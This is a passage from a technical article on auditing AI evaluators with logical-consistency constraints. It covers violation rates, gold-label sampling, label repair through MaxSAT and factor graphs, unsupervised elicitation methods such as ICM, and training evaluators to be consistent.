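| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Exact model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and date |
| Violation rate | 12 of 50 pairs, or 24% |
| 95% interval | 14% to 37% |
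| Noise floor from repeated runs | 6% |
| Violations by difficulty | 2 of 25 easy pairs, 10 of 25 hard pairs |
| Trivial baselines | Always "true": 100%; coin tosses: 50% |
| Errors proved by the violations | At least 12 of 100 labels |
| Gold sample from the 38 unbroken pairs | 3 of 20 labels wrong |

The interval matters when the auditor wants to generalise beyond these pairs. Its lower end is 14%. Each broken pair has one error in two labels, so the violations support an error rate of at least 7%, rather than 12%, on similar statements.

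The auditor should use a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the evaluator, because an evaluator that uses a wrong rule can make hard items look easy. For comparisons, the best measure is a human ranking, which lets the auditor report consistency separately for items ranked close together and items ranked far apart. Brocai and Becker suggest disagreement between human raters as a possible substitute, but they know of no systematic study of how well it reflects the gap in quality between two items.

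The auditor should test the baselines on the same constraints and gold labels as the evaluator. Since always answering "true" breaks only the negation rules, a low violation rate on those rules is stronger evidence of accuracy than a low rate on implication rules. For comparisons, the baselines should include one that chooses by length. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how far human agreement with the gold labels exceeds that of the best surface-only predictor. If the difference is close to zero, a high score on those labels is no evidence that a judge uses more than surface features.

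Agreement with gold labels also needs to be corrected for chance. Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. They recommend testing judges on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness, because rankings can differ between them. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Auditors who draw a gold sample from their own task don't have to guess which benchmark is more like that task.

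Even a small gold sample can greatly narrow the accuracy estimate if the auditor takes it from the items that broke no constraint. In the example, each broken pair is known to contain one error, so the only uncertainty is about the 76 labels in the other 38 pairs. The auditor picks 20 of those pairs at random and has people label one item from each. Three of the evaluator's 20 labels are wrong, or 15%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 36%. That suggests about 11 errors among the 76 labels, with an interval from 4 to 27. Adding the 12 proven errors gives an estimated accuracy of 77%, with an interval from 61% to 84%. The violations alone were consistent with any accuracy from 12% to 88%.

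## Correcting inconsistent labels

A violated constraint doesn't show which of its labels is wrong. The auditor can rerun the evaluator, send the items to a human, discard them, or compute the most plausible labelling that satisfies all the constraints. The right choice depends on what caused the violation and what the labels are for. In every case the auditor should keep the original labels, because a violation rate computed after correction measures only how well the correction worked.

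### Asking again, asking a human and discarding

Asking an evaluator the same question several times takes little compute, and using its most common answer removes most random flips. Correcting a mistake that the evaluator makes every time requires giving it new information. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) describes an early system that stores a model's answers and asks questions again with related answers in the prompt.

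Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) use a similar loop on long answers in *FACTCORRECTOR*. A fact-checking program flags false claims, and a language model rewrites the answer using those claims and the passages linked to them. The loop stops when enough claims pass or a rewrite brings no improvement. The researchers measured the improvement with the same fact-checking program, so part of the gain may come from rewriting the text to suit that program.

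Violations show which items to have a human check, and the human's judgement doesn't depend on the evaluator. In the earlier example, the evaluator called a sparrow an insect but correctly denied that it has six legs, antennae or an exoskeleton. A human who corrects the insect label resolves all three violations.

In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) choose which of a judge's pairwise verdicts people should review. Their method starts with a few human-checked verdicts, uses similar comparisons to estimate how likely a human is to agree with each of the others, and sends the uncertain ones for review. They warn that the audit can preserve and amplify the judge's bias if the judge itself makes the first split into trusted and doubtful verdicts and that split never changes. AURA revises the split every round, but similar comparisons can share the same mistake, so an auditor should also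 send reviewers a random sample of the verdicts that look safe.

Discarding inconsistently labeled items makes most sense for training data, when there is plenty of it and a wrong label does more harm than a missing one. It is a poor choice when the labels are used to estimate a quantity, such as the share of toxic comments, because hard items break more constraints and the items that remain are easier than the original set.

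### Finding the cheapest repair

The auditor can instead look for the set of changes that restores consistency at the lowest cost. Changing a label that the evaluator holds with probability p costs its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so confident labels are expensive to change. Suppose the evaluator gives these answers about the sparrow:

| Statement | Label | Confidence | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
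| A sparrow is a bird | true | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Every bird has feet | true | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| A sparrow has feet | false | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Changing any one of the three labels would satisfy the rule. Changing the third adds the smallest penalty, so the repair marks "a sparrow has feet" as true.

The log-odds are the right cost if the confidences are accurate and the errors independent. Changing a label then multiplies the probability of the whole labelling by (1 − p) / p, so the cheapest repair is also the most probable consistent labelling. It may still be wrong. In the example, its probability is

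0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.64

With many linked items, finding the repair with the lowest total penalty is a weighted MaxSAT problem, for which ready-made solvers exist. *BeliefBank* (2021), the later version of the memory system, relied on constraints that people had collected in advance. The next year, Mitchell and colleagues published ConCoRD, which uses a second model to find the links between a model's answers. Since the second model can be wrong, ConCoRD lets the solver break a link for a penalty of −ln(1 − p), where p is the second model's confidence in the link. Breaking the sparrow rule would carry a penalty of 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9, so the solver would change the third label. At a confidence of 0.5, the penalty would be only 0.69, and the solver would leave the contradiction in place.

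On BeliefBank's 12,636 facts, ConCoRD raised the F-score from 0.831 to 0.914 for the smaller of two Macaw models and from 0.855 to 0.931 for the larger. It also cut the smaller model's violation rate from 16.5% to 8.0%. Oddly, the hand-collected rules helped less than the estimated links, raising the F-scores only to 0.862 and 0.905. The model that estimated the links probably contributed knowledge that the rules lacked, in which case consistency alone doesn't explain the gain. ConCoRD also needed some gold labels to set the balance between answers and links, and the team used 1,072 separate facts for this.

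### When a repair spreads the error

The same method can make good labels worse. Suppose the evaluator labels a sparrow an insect with 95% confidence, and correctly denies that it has six legs, antennae and an exoskeleton with 70% confidence each. The penalty for changing the insect label is 2.94, while the penalty for changing all three denials is 3 × 0.847 = 2.54. The solver therefore keeps the insect label and reverses the three denials, which makes the labels consistent but reduces accuracy from 75% to zero.

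Small differences can change which label the solver corrects. If the evaluator were 75% confident in each denial, changing all three would carry a penalty of 3.30, and the solver would correct the insect label instead. Adding a fourth feature, denied with 70% confidence, would have the same effect. The result therefore depends on how well calibrated the confidences are and on which items are in the batch.

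Conversely, several wrong answers about a bird's features can overturn the correct premise "this is a bird". Mitchell and colleagues worried that a few spurious answers would do this even when most of the others supported the premise. They added a term that favours labellings in which both the premise and its consequence are true, which improved the results on every dataset.

Auditors can guard against wrong repairs by comparing the best repair with the next best. In the insect example, the costs differ by 0.40, so by the evaluator's own confidences the wrong repair is only 1.5 times as probable as the right one. An auditor should have a human review any case this close.

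Sometimes two repairs tie for best. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, gives each pair of statements a weight from −1 for inconsistent to +1 for consistent, then splits the statements into two groups so that the inconsistent pairs fall on opposite sides. If A and B support each other and both conflict with C, the best split puts A and B on one side and C on the other, but the weights don't determine which side is true and which is false. Huntsman breaks the tie by accepting the side that contains an established fact. If there is no such fact, a person has to choose.

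### Factor graphs and copied evidence

A repair gives only the best labelling and doesn't show how close the alternatives were. A factor graph can give a probability for each label. It scores each labelling by multiplying one term for each item and one for each link, then divides by the total over all labellings to get a joint distribution. In the sparrow example, the probability that a sparrow has feet rises from 30% to 75%. The contradiction also lowers the probability of the premise that every bird has feet from 90% to 75%, although the repair left that label unchanged.

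*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses a factor graph to check long answers, and FactCorrector uses the same program. A language model splits the answer into claims, and a search of Wikipedia or Google retrieves passages about them. The claims and passages are the graph's nodes. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5 of being true, and each passage with 0.99. Another model call determines whether a passage entails or contradicts a claim, and with what probability p. The factor for an entailment is 1 − p if the passage is true and the claim false, and p otherwise. The factor for a contradiction is 1 − p if both are true, and p otherwise.

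Suppose one passage supports a claim at 0.9, another contradicts it at 0.8, and we take both passages as true. The products are

claim true: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
claim false: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69. If the search also finds a copy of the supporting passage on another website, the products become 0.9² × 0.2 = 0.162 and 0.1² × 0.8 = 0.008, and the probability rises to 0.95, although the copy adds no evidence.

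FactReasoner removes duplicate passages, but it can miss a reworded copy. Its full version also links passages to one another, but an "equivalent" link between the two copies doesn't stop them from being counted twice. The link only makes the passages likely to be true or false together, so both still count in favour of the claim and the probability stays at 0.95. This could matter in practice, since Marinescu and colleagues found that most of the links between passages were equivalences. Some of those passages may be independent reports that should count separately, so an auditor has to trace where they came from and enter each original source once.

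FactReasoner was tested on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with an average of 31 claims each. Human annotators had marked each claim as supported or not. The table compares three versions of FactReasoner, all built on models from 2024.

| Method | Granite 3.0 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted judge | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| FactReasoner, passages retrieved for each claim only | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
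| FactReasoner, every passage linked to every claim | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| FactReasoner, passages also linked to each other | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The figures are F-scores. The simplest version uses the same probability calculation as the others but does no better than a prompted judge. The gain appears when each claim is checked against all the passages, so most of it probably comes from the extra evidence, not the factor graph. But with three passages per claim, checking 31 claims this way takes up to 2,883 link judgements, compared with 31 for a prompted judge.

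The method also depends heavily on the links. When a small BERT-based model judged them, the F-score fell from 0.83 to 0.53. On four other datasets, which had no gold labels, FactReasoner found roughly as many supported claims as its competitors.

### What loops do to the probabilities

Large sets of densely linked items need approximate inference. A common method is belief propagation, in which each item repeatedly passes each neighbour a summary of the evidence it has received from the others. This gives exact answers if the links form a tree. If the links form a loop, an item's own evidence can return to it and be counted as independent support.

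For example, suppose three comments are linked in a triangle, and each link makes matching labels four times as likely as different ones. The judge gives the first comment a 70% chance of being toxic and the other two 50%. The other two add no evidence, so the correct probability for the first comment is 70%. Belief propagation converges to 78%. If we remove one link to break the loop, belief propagation gives 70%.

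In other graphs the numbers never settle. FactReasoner uses a different approximation, Weighted Mini-Buckets, which splits large calculations into smaller ones and ignores some of the dependence between them. This approximation also becomes less reliable when the loops are dense. Before trusting either method, an auditor can cut out a few small pieces of the graph and compare the approximate probabilities with exact ones.

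### Choosing labels that predict each other

All these methods start from the evaluator's confidence in each label. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for a complete set of labels that a pretrained language model finds easy to predict from one another. Its score is

α × Σ log P(label of i | all other labels) − contradictions

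The first part is a pseudo-likelihood, with the weaknesses described earlier. The second part counts pairs that break a simple rule, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled correct. The weight α usually starts at 50, so even a tiny gain in predictability can outweigh a contradiction. The search therefore removes contradictions directly as well:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
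2. Pick another example, favouring those linked to examples that already have labels, and give it the label the model finds most likely.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the best.
4. Accept the result if the score rises. If it falls, accept it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.

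Step 2 can also pick an example that already has a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels. They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K, which involves judging solutions to maths problems. They used the 70B version for TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and for Alpaca, which involves comparing chatbot answers. The next table gives accuracy on test questions. CCS is an older method that uses a model's internal state and relies only on consistency between a statement and its negation.

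| Task | Trained on human or gold labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

ICM almost matched gold labels on the first two tasks. On Alpaca, it beat labels from single human annotators when both were judged against the majority vote of four people. The team also used ICM to train a reward model, and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. Those scores came from another reward model, so they are weaker evidence than the results in the table.

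CCS's low scores suggest that logical consistency alone is not enough to produce accurate labels. Removing the contradiction rule from ICM lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. On Alpaca, the search without the rule almost always gave every item the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. The rule thus mainly prevents bad solutions, while the accuracy comes from knowledge already in the pretrained model.

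### When something other than truth is easier to predict

ICM can't find a concept that the model doesn't associate with the task. When Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

More worryingly, the method may find the wrong concept. Suppose ten political statements could be labelled by truth or by party, and the model gives each label, given the others, a probability of 0.8 under the truth labelling and 0.95 under the party labelling. The summed log-probabilities are −2.23 for truth and −0.51 for party, so the method chooses the party labels. The contradiction rule may not help, because a statement and its opposite can get different labels under both schemes.

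Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found this kind of failure in real data. In a set of political statements, each with a truth rating and an unrelated political stance, most of their methods picked up the stance even when prompted to judge truth. In news comments, the methods picked up toxicity more than other features, such as sexual explicitness. Adding exclamation marks to some maths solutions, or a character who agreed with them, could also mislead the methods. The experiments, run on Llama 3.1 8B, didn't include ICM, but they included a method that uses less compute, repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels, and had produced labels of similar accuracy to ICM's.

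They also tested training sets in which 99% or all of the examples belonged to one class, and sets that mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. None of the methods performed reliably well on any of these challenges. Combining several methods, or adding gold labels from an easier task, helped only partly. Lopsided sets matter particularly to auditors because toxic comments, malicious code and other things evaluators look for are often rare.

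Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical defence. They define the coherence of a labelling as its joint log-probability under the model, adding one label at a time and conditioning on those already there. A more coherent labelling takes fewer bits to write down. Choosing it is therefore a form of regularization, the standard practice of preferring simple explanations so as not to overfit. With N gold labels, the penalty on a labelling that takes b bits is

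√( (2b + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N )

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Accuracy on new items should fall below accuracy on the gold labels by no more than this penalty. For a labelling of 50 bits and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.23 with 1,000 gold labels. With 100 it is 0.73, which guarantees almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this type, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the model closest to the process that generates the correct labels. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available.

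This proof doesn't resolve the objections. It assumes some gold labels, and the claim that the method also works with none rests partly on a conjecture. The score that ICM optimises is also only related to the one in the proof. Most importantly, the argument requires the model to be a good guide to the labels the auditor wants. If a model predicts political stance more easily than truth, its most coherent labelling can be the wrong one, which is what Canavan and colleagues observed.

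Even a few gold labels from the task itself can reveal that a coherent labelling is based on something other than truth. Out of 20 gold labels, a truth-based labelling that is 90% accurate should match about 18, while one based on an unrelated political stance should match about 10. More coherence can't replace this check, because both labellings may be highly coherent.

### Training an evaluator to be consistent

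A developer can train the evaluator to break fewer constraints instead of correcting its labels each time. Yu and colleagues did this by filtering the training data. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models in both orders. Wherever the verdicts formed a cyclic component, they ranked the answers in it by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that didn't fit the ranking. They then trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining data, about 80% of the original.

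| Qwen2.5-7B trained on | Answers in cyclic components | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Filtered verdicts | 50.5% | 67.1% |

The filter clearly improved consistency, while removing the same amount of data at random had almost no effect. Some of the improvement may come from reduced position bias. When a pair's verdict changes with the order of the answers, the filter discards at least one of the two verdicts, so the model trains on fewer examples of that bias.

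Accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, or about four of the test's roughly 650 questions. The filtered model was far more consistent than Qwen2.5-Max but agreed with humans slightly less often (67.1% against 68.9%). This test may understate the benefit, because people agreed with one another only about 66% of the time, which leaves little room to improve.

Violations can disappear without any gain in accuracy. Each of the 12 broken negation pairs from the previous section contains one error. Training that makes the labels in a pair opposite leaves either no errors or two. If it gets nine pairs right, six errors remain. If it gets only six right, 12 errors remain, as many as before. In both cases the violation rate is zero, so the audit can no longer detect the remaining errors.

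Whether training helps therefore depends on how often it resolves contradictions correctly. It should do so more often when the wrong labels are random flips than when they come from a confident mistake, for the same reason that the smallest repair failed in the insect example.

A developer who trains an evaluator for consistency can keep some of the audit's value by leaving whole types of constraint out of training. For instance, an evaluator trained on negation can still be audited on implication and conjunction. Testing negation on new items isn't enough, because the evaluator can learn to give opposite answers to any statement and its negation without getting more of them right. The developer should also measure accuracy on the same gold sample before and after training. The sample should include items that violated no constraint before training, since training can introduce errors in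 them without causing a violation.
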